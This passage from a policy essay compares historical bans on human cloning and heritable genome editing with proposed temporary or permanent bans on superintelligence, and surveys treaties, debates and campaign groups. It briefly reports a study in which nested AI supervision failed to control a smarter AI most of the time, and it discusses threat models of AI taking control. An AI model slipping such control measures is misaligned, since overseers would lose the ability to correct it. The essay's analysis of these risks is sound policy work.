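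The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) binds the countries that ratify it. It prohibits any attempt to create a human being "genetically identical" to another, living or dead, and defines this as having the same set of genes in the cell nucleus. Laurance reported in The Independent that 19 European countries signed it at the start. Britain supported the ban but couldn't sign because it hadn't yet signed the parent treaty, the Oviedo Convention on human rights and biomedicine. The protocol came into force on 1 March 2001.

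The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998) bases the ban on human cloning "first and foremost" on human dignity. The drafters thought cloning would turn people into instruments and let somebody else fix their genetic make-up in advance. They concluded that cloning would not be justified even in a future case where nobody seemed to be using the cloned child as an instrument. People who say "never" to superintelligence on principle reason in the same way.

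The protocol is much easier to leave than its reasoning suggests. Any country can withdraw by writing to the Secretary General, and its obligations end three to four months later. MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence would be much harder to leave, even though it is meant to be temporary. The protocol also lets each country define "human being", so governments can disagree about whether the ban covers an embryo that nobody intends to implant.

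### Agreement that didn't become law

President George W. Bush's new Council on Bioethics returned to the question in *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002). All 17 members who gave a view wanted to ban cloning to produce children. They rejected a "mere moratorium" because it might waste the country's best chance to ban the practice permanently before somebody cloned a child.

The Council's members split over cloning for research. Seven would have permitted it with regulation, three wanted a moratorium and seven wanted a ban. When they had to recommend a policy, ten backed a four-year moratorium and seven backed regulated research, so the seven who wanted a ban had presumably joined the three who wanted to wait. One other member took no position, according to PBS NewsHour's *President's Council Rejects Complete Cloning Ban* (2002). The Council described the moratorium as a partial step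 for people who favoured a permanent ban, since it would give them four years to persuade everyone else.

The campaign against superintelligence relies on the same kind of alliance, in which people who would prefer "never" settle for "not yet". The 2002 terms were risky for those who wanted a permanent ban, because if Congress took no further action, the moratorium would lapse and research cloning would be legal again.

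Congress enacted neither the ban nor the moratorium. According to the Council, nearly everyone wanted to stop people cloning children, but earlier bills had failed because opponents of embryo research insisted that a ban cover research, while its supporters insisted on exempting it. The United States still has no federal law specifically against reproductive cloning, although some states have banned it.

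Governments failed again at the United Nations, where four years of talks that began with the aim of a treaty against reproductive cloning produced only a non-binding declaration. The General Assembly adopted the *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration asks states to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life".

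China, India, France and the United Kingdom opposed reproductive cloning but voted against the declaration, according to the United Nations press release on the vote. Several countries that voted no complained that its wording could be read as a ban on research cloning too. Norway prohibited both kinds of cloning at home but voted no because the text lacked consensus. Singapore's representative said that every country still wanted to ban reproductive cloning, but that others had hijacked the initiative.

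Opponents of superintelligence could likewise lose a ban they agree on by tying it to one they disagree about, such as a ban on AGI or on human enhancement. But the status of embryos wasn't the only reason for the wider cloning ban. The President's Council accepted that, if preventing cloned children were the only aim, the most prudent law would forbid creating cloned embryos at all, since there would then be none to implant. A ban on AGI would similarly stop development further short of superintelligence, but it would be harder to pass.

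### Editing inherited genes

The rules on heritable genome editing have come under much more pressure than those on cloning. Heritable editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention (1997) forbids any intervention that aims to alter the genes of a person's descendants. According to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, it binds the 30 member states that have ratified the convention.

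Article 13 has no end date, but people disagree about whether its drafters meant it to be permanent. The Center for Genetics and Society's *CGS at the Oviedo Convention's 20th Anniversary* reports that Jonathan Montgomery, a professor at University College London, claimed the ban was originally intended to be temporary. A committee began re-examining Article 13 in November 2020. The Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022) gives the committee's finding that, in view of both the science and the ethics, "the conditions were not met" for changing the ban. This is the language of "not yet", though the committee didn't say what would meet the conditions.

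In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. In March 2019 Eric Lander and other scientists called in Nature for a moratorium on births from gene-edited embryos. They suggested about five years and said they didn't want a permanent ban.

Six years later, with that period over, three professional bodies asked for ten more years: the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy. Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing* presents their call as an extension of the earlier moratorium. ISCT (2025) gives three reasons: too little evidence of safety, too few patients who would need the technique, and no worldwide agreement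 on the ethics.

The end date has already begun to move later. The three bodies repeated their call that November, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), because companies were trying to make the practice normal. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) argued against heritable editing for "at least the next 10 years". The ten years in the original call would end in 2035, whereas theirs would run until at least 2036.

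The safety objection has weakened. *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks* (Hurt, 2026) describes work that Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University announced in June 2026. Older methods cut both strands of DNA and sometimes destroyed whole chromosomes. Egli's group used base editing, which changes single letters without cutting both strands, and detected no chromosomal damage in the embryos. The researchers still called clinical use premature.

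Companies are preparing for embryo editing. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), Cathy Tie, the chief executive of Origin Genomics, says hundreds of millions of people have diseases that embryo editing could keep out of the next generation. Most couples at risk can already avoid passing on a disease by screening IVF embryos. In TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*, the Stanford law professor Hank Greely says editing would help only "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction". The same article describes a couple for whom screening may not be enough. They wanted three or four children, but after three rounds of IVF they had eight embryos with normal chromosomes, and only three of those lacked the father's variant for a nerve disease.

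Some governments have tightened their rules in response. In July 2026 Japan passed a law that adds criminal penalties, starting in July 2027, for transferring edited embryos to a womb, according to *Японія запровадить покарання за репродуктивне редагування геному* (2026) in the Ukrainian outlet UA.News. The law still allows basic research. Tsutomu Sawai, a professor at Hiroshima University, welcomed the law but thinks new safety data or a change in ethical views could justify revisiting the ban.

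### Did dignity last longer than safety?

The European cloning protocol, which is based on dignity, has been in force for a quarter of a century. The American commission's ban, which was based on safety, never became law, but Congress also failed to pass the permanent ban that the President's Council wanted. The American failures are therefore weak evidence about whether dignity or safety is the stronger basis for a lasting ban.

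Temporary bans that became law are a better test, and they also lasted. California banned human cloning for five years in 1997 and made the ban permanent in 2002, before it expired. Israel passed a five-year ban on cloning and heritable gene editing at the end of 1998 and renewed it more than once.

Nobody can tell from these cases whether dignity or safety mattered more, because cloning stayed unsafe. A legislator who objected only to the risk and one who objected on principle could both vote for renewal. India's representative at the United Nations cited doubts about safety, success, usefulness and ethics. The two objections would lead to different votes only if cloning became safe. In CBHD's *To Clone or Not to Clone*, the Council's executive director expects the consensus against cloning to face its first test when the first clone is born.

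Earlier changes of mind about reproduction suggest that it might not pass that test. Many people thought IVF was an affront to human dignity until healthy babies were born. Britain, which has never joined the Oviedo Convention, legalised mitochondrial donation in 2015, after families affected by mitochondrial disease had campaigned for it. The procedure replaces a small, inherited part of an embryo's DNA.

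Cloning bans have faced little opposition, probably mainly because few people want cloning. Infertile couples usually want a baby, which IVF or a donor can often give them, and very few want a genetic copy of somebody. More people want embryo editing. Article 13, which restricts it, is still in force, but companies, patients and some ethicists are pressing to change it, even though it belongs to the same treaty system as the cloning protocol and rests on similar ideas.

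The ban on selling human organs is hard to explain by low demand. Thousands of people die each year waiting for a kidney, and many would gladly pay for one. Almost every country except Iran still forbids the sale, largely because people think it degrades the seller and exploits the poor. The United States has done so since 1984. A ban based on dignity can therefore last for decades despite strong demand, although some kidneys are still sold on the black market.

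### How far the comparison carries

Superintelligence differs from cloning in most of the ways that made cloning easy to ban.

| | Cloning a child | Editing an embryo | Building superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Very few would-be parents | Some families with inherited diseases | Anyone who wants the cures or wealth it might bring |
| Profit | Small | A specialised part of fertility medicine | The goal of several large companies |
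| Military value | Almost none | Little for now | Possibly decisive |
| Detection | Easy to hide in a clinic, but a DNA test would expose the child | Easy to hide, and some edits resemble natural variants | Hard to hide in a huge data centre, easier if training becomes cheap |
| What the ban covers | A person with the same nuclear genes as another | Changes intended for descendants | Disputed, from dangerous capabilities to superiority at nearly every task |

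Superintelligence differs from human cloning most in its military value. On this point, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, Joy's model for giving up dangerous knowledge, is a closer precedent than any cloning law. Its ban is permanent, and nearly every country has joined. The Soviet Union joined too, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which the treaty had no inspectors to detect.

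The world survived that violation, and it also survived He's experiment. A few violations of bans on cloning and embryo editing are tolerable because the damage is limited and courts can punish the offender afterwards. Members of the President's Council who favoured research cloning relied on the threat of punishment, arguing that nobody could claim credit for cloning a child without facing prosecution. A government that secretly built superintelligence wouldn't need the credit, and if it lost control, there might be no courts left to prosecute anyone. A ban on superintelligence has to prevent the first violation, so it needs inspection far more than a cloning ban does.

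Superintelligence is easier to ban while leaders believe it would kill everyone, including them. A president who believes this has no use for it, however much he wants its military power, so much of the demand disappears. The demand would return if somebody solved alignment, because a superintelligence would then be both safe for its owner and extremely useful.

That is a problem for people who say "never". Their ban would be tested most when profit, military advantage and the hope of cures all counted against it, and cloning law has never had to withstand similar pressure. Bans on the organ trade show that moral objections can hold out against desperate need, but selling organs offers no military advantage. The abolition of slavery is a more encouraging precedent, since governments permanently renounced a hugely profitable practice on moral grounds. Even so, abolition took generations and,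 in the United States, a civil war, and illegal slavery continues. Cloning and embryo editing are better precedents for "not yet", because they show that governments and scientists can hold back a technology for decades while its safety is in doubt.

### When a pause doesn't end

Some critics worry that a pause would last too long. Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argued in 2023 that a temporary pause on AI might become indefinite, even if its supporters didn't intend that. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end.

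His main example is Germany. In March 2011, after the nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan, Angela Merkel's government suspended its plan to extend the lives of German reactors and shut the oldest ones for three months, but they never reopened. By the summer parliament had voted to close the others by 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023.

Barnett expects something similar with AI for several reasons. A requirement to prove safety could go unmet for decades. People with other motives, such as fear of losing their jobs, could take up the cause and prolong the ban. A pause that limited only training could also become harder to lift over time. Chips would keep improving, so lifting the pause would allow a sudden jump in capability. That jump would grow the longer officials waited, which would give them more reason to keep waiting.

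Barnett contrasts moratoriums that ended quickly with ones that became lasting bans. In 1974, biologists stopped some experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They resumed after agreeing on rules for containing the organisms at a conference the following year. In 2014, the American government paused funding for research that could make certain viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in 2017. Barnett counts cloning, germline editing and the 1958 nuclear test moratorium among the lasting bans. He says governments wrote the test moratorium into the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

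The nuclear test example is weaker than he suggests, because the moratorium collapsed in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The treaty came after two more years of explosions and still allowed underground tests. In Germany, a previous government had already agreed in the early 2000s to phase out nuclear power, and Merkel had delayed the closures only months before Fukushima. A large movement had wanted a permanent end for decades, and the accident gave it the opportunity. Germany could also afford to keep the reactors shut because it had other sources of electricity.

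The biologists who stopped their experiments in 1974 wanted to resume them and could say what would make the work acceptable. Many supporters of a temporary ban on superintelligence also want the technology's benefits eventually, but they have no agreed containment rules and they rely on allies who never want the ban to end. If the ban succeeded, those allies could become its most committed defenders, like the German anti-nuclear movement.

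Barnett also thinks an indefinite pause would be very hard to maintain. He compares AI to tax havens, which survive because a country can gain so much by undercutting the rest. A country that broke the pause could become enormously rich, so he expects only a worldwide police state could maintain it for more than a few decades. This argument is in tension with his prediction that the pause would tend to continue. Both claims could be true if cautious countries kept the ban while others broke it, which would be a bad result for both camps. Strong demand could also end a pause too early.

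Which of these happens partly depends on what the law says should follow if legislators do nothing. American politicians failed for years to pass a cloning ban that nearly all of them supported, so a stalemate over superintelligence is quite likely. Developers could end a ban with a sunset clause just by blocking its renewal, while opponents of superintelligence could keep a ban with no end date just by blocking its repeal. A law could combine the two by keeping the ban in force unless legislators vote to lift it, and requiring them to hold a public vote every five years, after an independent report like the one the 1997 commission wanted. Supporters of "not yet" would then have a regular chance to end the ban.

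## What the two sides disagree about and what each would do now

People who say "not yet" and people who say "never" could both accept a law that keeps a ban in force and makes legislators vote on it every five years. They would often vote differently, because they disagree on four points. Evidence is relevant to all four, though it wouldn't persuade everyone who says "never" on principle.

### Whether anyone can ever show that superintelligence is safe

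Much of the disagreement depends on whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, and researchers can study that without building a superintelligence. Before training a stronger model, they could write down how they expect it to behave in unfamiliar situations, then check whether they were right. If their forecasts held through several large jumps in capability, someone who says "never" because of risk should become less sure. If methods that worked on one model kept failing on the next, supporters of "not yet" should expect a much longer wait.

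In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate from November 2025, Shapira asked Ball and Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, about the 2025 Statement's demand. Tegmark described a paper he had written with three students on one popular proposal for control, in which people supervise a slightly smarter AI, which supervises a smarter one, and so on. In their most optimistic scenario, he said, control failed 92% of the time. The figure covers only one method and depends on the paper's assumptions. A method that still looked reliable after critics had analysed it the same way would be evidence against "never".

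Ball repeated his objection that researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to learn whether it was safe. He added that aircraft regulators check a plane's parts, down to the chemistry of the turbine blades, rather than asking for proof that it won't crash. Tegmark answered that nuclear companies must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before they may start building, but can choose how to design the plant to meet that limit. Ball then asked what a company could be required to show about a system that can do almost anything. So it matters whether a superintelligence could have parts that people can test separately. Today's large neural networks mostly don't have such parts, but the systems of many readable components that Aguirre describes might.

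Researchers could also test the expert reviewers by mixing deliberately flawed safety arguments in with real ones. If the reviewers missed one planted flaw in five, their approval of a design would mean little. A much lower miss rate would help answer people who expect the experts to fool themselves, although planted flaws may be easier to find than ones nobody has thought of.

### Whether anything of great value lies beyond tools

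Tegmark thinks tools such as AlphaFold and self-driving cars can provide many of the benefits people want. He believes self-driving cars could soon save over a million lives a year. He sees little advantage in a three-year sprint to superintelligence if people could build it safely in 20 years and use controllable tools until then.

Ball described a system, which he expects by roughly 2030, that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, fits a century of scientific progress into a decade, and is better than anyone at law and programming. He doesn't think it need be dangerous, and he asked why it wouldn't count as superintelligence. If it does count, a permanent ban on superintelligence would give up a large part of what people hope for from AI, but if it counts as a tool, the ban might give up fairly little. The two camps therefore can't agree on how much a permanent ban would give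 up until they agree on which systems it would cover.

A long ban would produce evidence about whether tools are enough. If tools had cured most cancers after 30 years, some supporters of "not yet" would be happy to wait longer. If tools had made no progress on dementia, and scientists could explain what kind of reasoning the tools lacked, anyone who had said "never" because tools were enough would have to reconsider. The evidence would always be incomplete, since nobody would know what a superintelligence might have discovered.

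### Whether one generation may decide for later ones

A later generation can lift a ban on superintelligence, but it probably can't undo a decision to build one. This is a good reason to wait, but it doesn't settle how long, because each generation that waits leaves the same choice to the next. People who say "never" can't bind their great-grandchildren anyway, so they can only pass a ban and explain the reasons for it, in the hope that later generations will keep the ban and still accept the reasons.

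They could, however, leave later generations less able to choose. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would require governments to ban the teaching and publishing of prohibited AI research. If that lasted a century, people might still have the right to decide about superintelligence but know too little to decide well. Supporters of "not yet" have a different problem, because whoever is alive when the conditions are met would make an irreversible choice for everyone after them. One remedy would be to require two approvals, 25 years apart. Anyone who objected that this was too slow would have to explain why going faster was worth the risk.

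If engineers could show that people would be able to switch off a superintelligence after 50 years and manage without it, building one would no longer be an irreversible decision. Experience with weaker AI offers some evidence on whether that is possible. If hospitals and power grids find that they can't go back to working without today's systems, there is little reason to trust a promise that people could give up a superintelligence later.

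### Whether a ban with an exit can resist pressure

Scher and colleagues use two nuclear treaties as precedents. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 required its members to decide after 25 years whether to continue it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had unlimited duration, but the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the limits. Two cases can't prove much, but they suggest that how long a treaty lasts depends more on what its members gain from it than on its terms about ending.

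The way governments handled early requests for exemptions would be the best evidence of whether a ban on superintelligence with conditions for lifting it could hold. Suppose a company asked to train a model far above the ban's limit and promised a cure for a common disease. If governments agreed without good evidence of safety, supporters of "not yet" should start to doubt that any condition would hold. If governments refused because the evidence fell short, even though the project was popular and profitable, people who say "never" would have less reason to distrust a ban with conditions.

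### Two plans for a ban

Governments can ban superintelligence without settling these questions, but the answers affect how they would design the ban. For example, in two detailed proposals, Stop AI calls for a permanent ban, while Scher and colleagues call for one that lasts until superintelligence can be built safely.

| | Stop AI | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Existing models | Destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4 | Keep them, but forbid further training of more than 10²³ operations |
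| New training | Ban runs above 10²⁵ operations at first, and later above 10¹² | Ban runs above 10²⁴, and inspect those between 10²² and 10²⁴ |
| Research | Shut down everything related to creating general-purpose AI | Restrict work that leads towards superintelligence, and encourage specialised applications |
| Duration | Permanent | Unlimited, but open to amendment |
| Who decides | A US agency whose members believe that control is impossible | The United States and China |

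Stop AI's first training limit is ten times looser than the treaty's. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Training another model like it would break the treaty's limit but not Stop AI's first limit, although the group's separate rule about models as capable as GPT-4 would probably forbid it.

The later limit of 10¹² operations is very low. One Nvidia H100, the AI chip that Scher and colleagues use as their yardstick, can perform that many in about a thousandth of a second. Stop AI compares the limit to IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, but its figure for Watson is operations per second, not a total, so the group may have confused the two measures. Taken literally, the limit would forbid nearly all modern neural networks. AlphaFold needed roughly 10²⁰ operations, which is a hundred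 million times Stop AI's limit but low enough that the treaty would not monitor it. Yet Stop AI says its limit would leave room for some innovation in specialised tools.

Stop AI expects better algorithms to make any fixed limit obsolete, which is a reason to want a very low one if the ban has to last. It calls the lower limit a "preemptive protection". If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, lowering the limit from 10²⁵ to 10¹² allows for about 27 years of progress, which is a lot for a temporary ban but not much for a permanent one. The treaty instead relies on slowing progress by restricting research on algorithms and on more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues dislike these restrictions, but they fear that without them ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they don't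 think monitoring those computers would be morally desirable.

Some of Stop AI's demands don't follow from "never". The group also wants to ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and to let the majority of a profession vote to keep AI tools out of its work. Someone could want superintelligence banned forever without supporting either of these measures.

### Old models and new research

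Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Developers had released many of them for anyone to download, so no government could recall every copy. The treaty therefore lets people keep using old models but is meant to stop them from making large improvements. It could also let companies keep running existing private models under supervision.

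Destroying private models is a bigger loss for someone who says "not yet" than for someone who says "never", since safety researchers could use them during the ban, though a later generation could train new ones if the methods survived. The danger of keeping them depends on what they can do. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. If a government signed such a treaty after companies had built models that could, keeping those models would be much riskier, and even supporters of "not yet" might want some of them destroyed.

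The two camps differ more sharply over alignment research. Scher and colleagues sketch a possible six-stage path. In the fifth stage, the world works on alignment, misuse, economic disruption and the concentration of power. The sixth is the "safe implementation of superintelligence". Stop AI would see no point in either stage. If nobody can ever control superintelligence, money is better spent on inspectors than on alignment research, and an apparent success in that research could do harm by tempting people to build superintelligence.

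The treaty leaves open what alignment researchers may do. It allows exemptions for safety evaluations but restricts training methods that would significantly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI. A method that makes a model follow instructions better can also make it more capable. A division of the treaty's technical body would sort restricted research into work that may continue under monitoring and work that is banned. An official who hopes to end the ban would probably let more alignment research continue than one who thinks such research is pointless.

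Ball also argues that if only an approved group may study superintelligence, that group becomes a monopoly, or perhaps a cartel of governments. This objection is stronger against "not yet" than against "never", because a permanent ban needn't allow anyone to work towards superintelligence. Supporters of "not yet" could reduce this risk by having several countries run separate alignment projects and publish whatever wouldn't help people build a more capable system.

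### The end clause and the people who control it

The treaty's text is closer to "never" than its purpose suggests. Its preamble describes preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", but its first article forbids anyone to develop superintelligence by any means. The treaty defines superintelligence by whether a system could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so a perfectly aligned system with that ability would still be illegal. The conditions for ending the ban appear only in the discussion around the treaty, so the ban isn't a conditional prohibition in the usual legal sense, and someone who says "never" could sign it.

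What happens later would depend on the Executive Council of the United States and China. The Council would hold a review conference every three years and appoint the director of the technical body to a four-year term, renewable once. If delay posed a security risk, the director could change the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

*The Perpetual Technological Cage* warns that the United States and China might build superintelligence themselves and use force to stop anyone else from doing so. The treaty would let its two Council members amend it to allow this, though Scher and colleagues expect the Council to expand. A country without a seat, such as Brazil, might therefore prefer a promise of "never" to "not yet", because other countries would decide whether to end the ban.

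Stop AI wants its agency's members to be experts in AI, to have no financial interest in it, and to believe that control is impossible. Supporters of "not yet" should want the first two requirements but couldn't accept the third. An agency whose members were sure that alignment was nearly solved would be just as unsuitable.

### Can the disagreement wait?

Many in the campaign think the two camps can have this argument later, because both want governments to stop the race first. There are good reasons for this view, since both of the plans above would end the largest training runs and track AI chips, and both would need years of diplomacy and inspection. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also help with unemployment, misuse and international instability, so people could support it without sharing their fear of misaligned AI.

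The gap between the camps is also small compared with the gap between them and their opponents. In Shapira's debate, Ball put the chance that AI takes control and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if companies may release superintelligence without anyone's approval. According to Wiblin, Ball thinks democratic government is meant to be reactive. In the debate, Ball argued for setting standards gradually, based on experience. Both camps could answer, as Tegmark did, that people may not survive the first mistake.

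The argument for waiting works well for the training limit. Governments could start at 10²⁴ operations and argue about far lower limits later, although the choice would become urgent if algorithms improved quickly. The argument also works for existing models, because a government that keeps them under guard can still destroy them later. It works for the end clause too, since a ban can leave out the conditions for lifting it, as the treaty does.

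Putting off the choice between "not yet" and "never" doesn't work for alignment research. If governments fund none of it for 20 years, supporters of "not yet" will have wasted the time the ban was meant to give them. If governments fund it heavily, they will create institutions and careers devoted to ending the ban, which people who say "never" have reason to resist from the start. The two sides could compromise by funding research that would also help detect or contain an illegal superintelligence, but they would still disagree about work whose main use is to build one.

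The first law might be a licensing requirement rather than a ban. Tegmark told Ball that legislators needn't define superintelligence and could instead make companies show independent experts that a system's harms are small enough to accept, much as drug companies do. He would be happy to begin with one requirement, a good quantitative case that the system won't overthrow the US government. This is a natural first step for people who say "not yet", because it is a ban in practice as long as nobody can make that case. But a licensing law would let any company that passes go ahead, so anyone who says "never" would have to oppose it or ask for a separate prohibition. Ball remarked that Tegmark had spent little time defending the ban itself.

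Decisions about whom to appoint can't wait either. Ball said he wouldn't support a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he wouldn't worry about the outcome. He worries more about a panel with a wider task, on which union representatives, for example, might reject a useful model because it would eliminate jobs. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders may want to lift the ban only after progress on unemployment and concentrated power, which would encourage the kind of panel Ball worries about. Each extra condition would give another group a reason to oppose lifting the ban, and people who say "never" could use those conditions to prolong it without persuading anyone that it should be permanent.

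## Where the campaign groups stand

Of the main groups campaigning against superintelligence, only Stop AI clearly demands a permanent ban. Most established groups would let a ban end once people knew how to build superintelligence safely, and several newer ones ask for something milder and don't give a duration. Some groups have fallen out with each other over how to campaign rather than over how long a ban should last.

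### What each group wants

Stop AI argues that no experiment can prove lasting safety. It also writes in its proposal that human thought "should always remain at the forefront of intelligence". A proof of safety would answer the first objection but not the second. The group could therefore appeal both to people who say "never" because of risk and to those who say it on principle.

It favours civil disobedience, such as blocking the entrances of AI companies, and hopes to involve 3.5% of Americans, about 12 million people, in peaceful protest. The figure comes from research on movements that tried to overthrow governments. That research doesn't show that the same share of the population could make a government give up a technology.

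The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, a network of national and local groups, in 2023. The group takes a "not yet" position with a very demanding condition. Its *FAQ* calls for a ban on more powerful general AI systems until people know how to build "provably safe AI" and have these systems under democratic control. Almost all existing AI would stay legal, and PauseAI says most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists.

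PauseAI's leaders have also described their aim less strictly. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, its chief executive, write in their mid-2026 funding appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, that humanity shouldn't build superintelligence "until or unless" people know how to keep it safe and under control. The words "or unless" allow for the possibility that nobody ever finds out. The two also call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and say they would support a better way of preventing catastrophe.

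PauseAI's main tactics are protests, lobbying and training volunteers. Da Rui and Fournes report that about 300 people joined a march in London in February 2026, which they call the largest AI safety protest to date. They say people who came because of AI's present harms ended up supporting a pause "of their own accord". A participant disputed this in the comments, saying that the organisers had agreed on the demand beforehand and nobody seemed to change their mind. The protest shows that people with different worries will march for the same demand, but it is poor evidence that they agree on what should follow a pause.

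Members' views can also differ from the group's official position. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join care much less about the risk of extinction than about other problems with AI. An artist who joined because AI companies copied her work, for example, might not care whether superintelligence is provably safe.

PauseAI US, a separate organisation, lobbies for an international treaty and demands a pause on the most advanced AI "until it is safe to proceed". The Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*, a profile of PauseAI US's founder and director, adds the condition that representative oversight must be in place. PauseAI US expects to do most good by shifting the "Overton window", the range of policies that people treat as reasonable, which would make more moderate safety measures easier to pass.

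Elmore doesn't promise that the pause will end with anyone building superintelligence. In an autumn 2026 interview with Shapira, *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, she said that a pause doesn't settle what people should do once they have more information and public buy-in and have deliberated democratically. The public could then decide to build superintelligence, wait longer or renounce it. Her position is still "not yet", but it leaves the later decision open, whereas Bourgon of MIRI already hopes for an aligned superintelligence.

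Elmore and Yudkowsky both want AI development to stop, but they disagree about consent. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which a superintelligence would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Elmore objects that Yudkowsky planned to transform the world without asking the people in it. Shapira, who volunteers for PauseAI US, thinks the idea already includes consent. This matters for any ban that requires public buy-in, because Shapira might accept an AI's estimate of people's considered wishes, while Elmore wants actual people to decide.

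ControlAI does more of its work in private. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, it grew out of Conjecture, an AI startup, in 2023. It doesn't organise demonstrations, though it once flew a blimp over an AI summit. Its best-known success is getting British MPs and members of the House of Lords to sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, first aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would then build international institutions strong enough to keep the restrictions in place, and after that researchers would work out how to build transformative AI under human control. The 20 years are a target for how long the first measures should hold, so the restrictions wouldn't lapse automatically, as Clinton's proposed cloning ban would have. Twenty years is also the longer of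 Bourgon's two estimates for how long an international halt might work.

MIRI and the Future of Life Institute both say "not yet", MIRI in its draft treaty and the Institute in its 2025 Statement. MIRI campaigns mainly through books, policy proposals and briefings. The Institute organises open letters and polls, and funds other parts of the movement. In 2025 PauseAI announced that a grant from the Institute would pay for new staff.

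According to Transformer, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, launched Evitable in 2025 to "inform and organize the public" about AI's risks to society. That purpose could serve either a "not yet" or a "never" ban.

### Newer groups with broader demands

Several populist groups have chosen demands that people can support without deciding between "not yet" and "never". Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026, wants to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 American election. Its long-term aim is a verifiable international agreement "to not build AI we cannot control". Such an agreement would allow a superintelligence that people could control, so in principle the ban could end. But the group doesn't explain in its summary how anyone would test for control.

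Team Human's pledge, *#TeamHuman*, comes from the Center for AI Safety and is promoted by popular online video creators. It calls for a "global slowdown through international agreements", not a ban. Companies could obey a slowdown and still reach superintelligence later. The pledge doesn't specify how fast development may proceed or when the slowdown should end.

Stop the AI Race makes a more precise demand, that the head of every major AI company publicly promise to pause if every other major company credibly does the same. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) describes a protest for this demand on 11 July, which went from OpenAI's office in San Francisco to Anthropic's headquarters. Robin Sloan, a writer, joined because the demand impressed him, and says he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. The demand answers companies that say they can't stop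 alone. It sets a condition for starting a pause but none for ending it, so both camps could support it.

Humans First began as a bipartisan campaign for AI regulation. The Dossier, a newsletter that is hostile to the group and calls it a front for wealthy donors, reports that in April 2026 Humans First decided to work only with conservative activists, under the Republican organiser Amy Kremer. People who support regulation can hold any view about how long a ban should last.

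Religious organisations have mostly joined wider coalitions instead of writing their own plans. The Congress of Christian Leaders, for example, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which would prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. This is a "not yet" text, although Johnnie Moore, the evangelical leader connected with the group, has called superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous.

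| Group | What it would restrict | For how long | Stated reason | Tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop AI | AGI and superintelligence | Permanently | Nobody can show it will stay safe, and human thought should stay ahead | Civil disobedience, protests |
| PauseAI | More powerful general AI | Until it is provably safe and under democratic control | Possible human extinction | Protests, lobbying, volunteer training |
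| PauseAI US | The most advanced AI | Until it is safe and under representative oversight | People should have a plan before going further | Lobbying, protests, public criticism of AI workers |
| ControlAI | Superintelligence | At least 20 years, then work on controllable AI | Possible human extinction | Briefing politicians, advertising |
| MIRI | Superintelligence and the research leading to it | Until people can build it safely | Present methods would probably kill everyone | Books, draft treaty, briefings |
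| Future of Life Institute | Superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in | Neither exists yet | Open letters, polls, grants |
| Evitable | No ban in its stated purpose | Not stated there | Risks to society as a whole | Informing and organising the public |
| Humans in Control | AI that people can't control | Open | AI should help people, not replace them | Local organising, elections |
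| Team Human | The speed of AI development | Open | AI is outpacing people's ability to control it | Online pledge, video creators |
| Stop the AI Race | New frontier models, if all major companies agree | Open | No company has to stop alone | Marches |
| Congress of Christian Leaders | Superintelligence, through a joint declaration | Until there is scientific consensus on safety | Keeping humans in charge of AI | Endorsing joint statements |

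### How Stop AI came out of PauseAI

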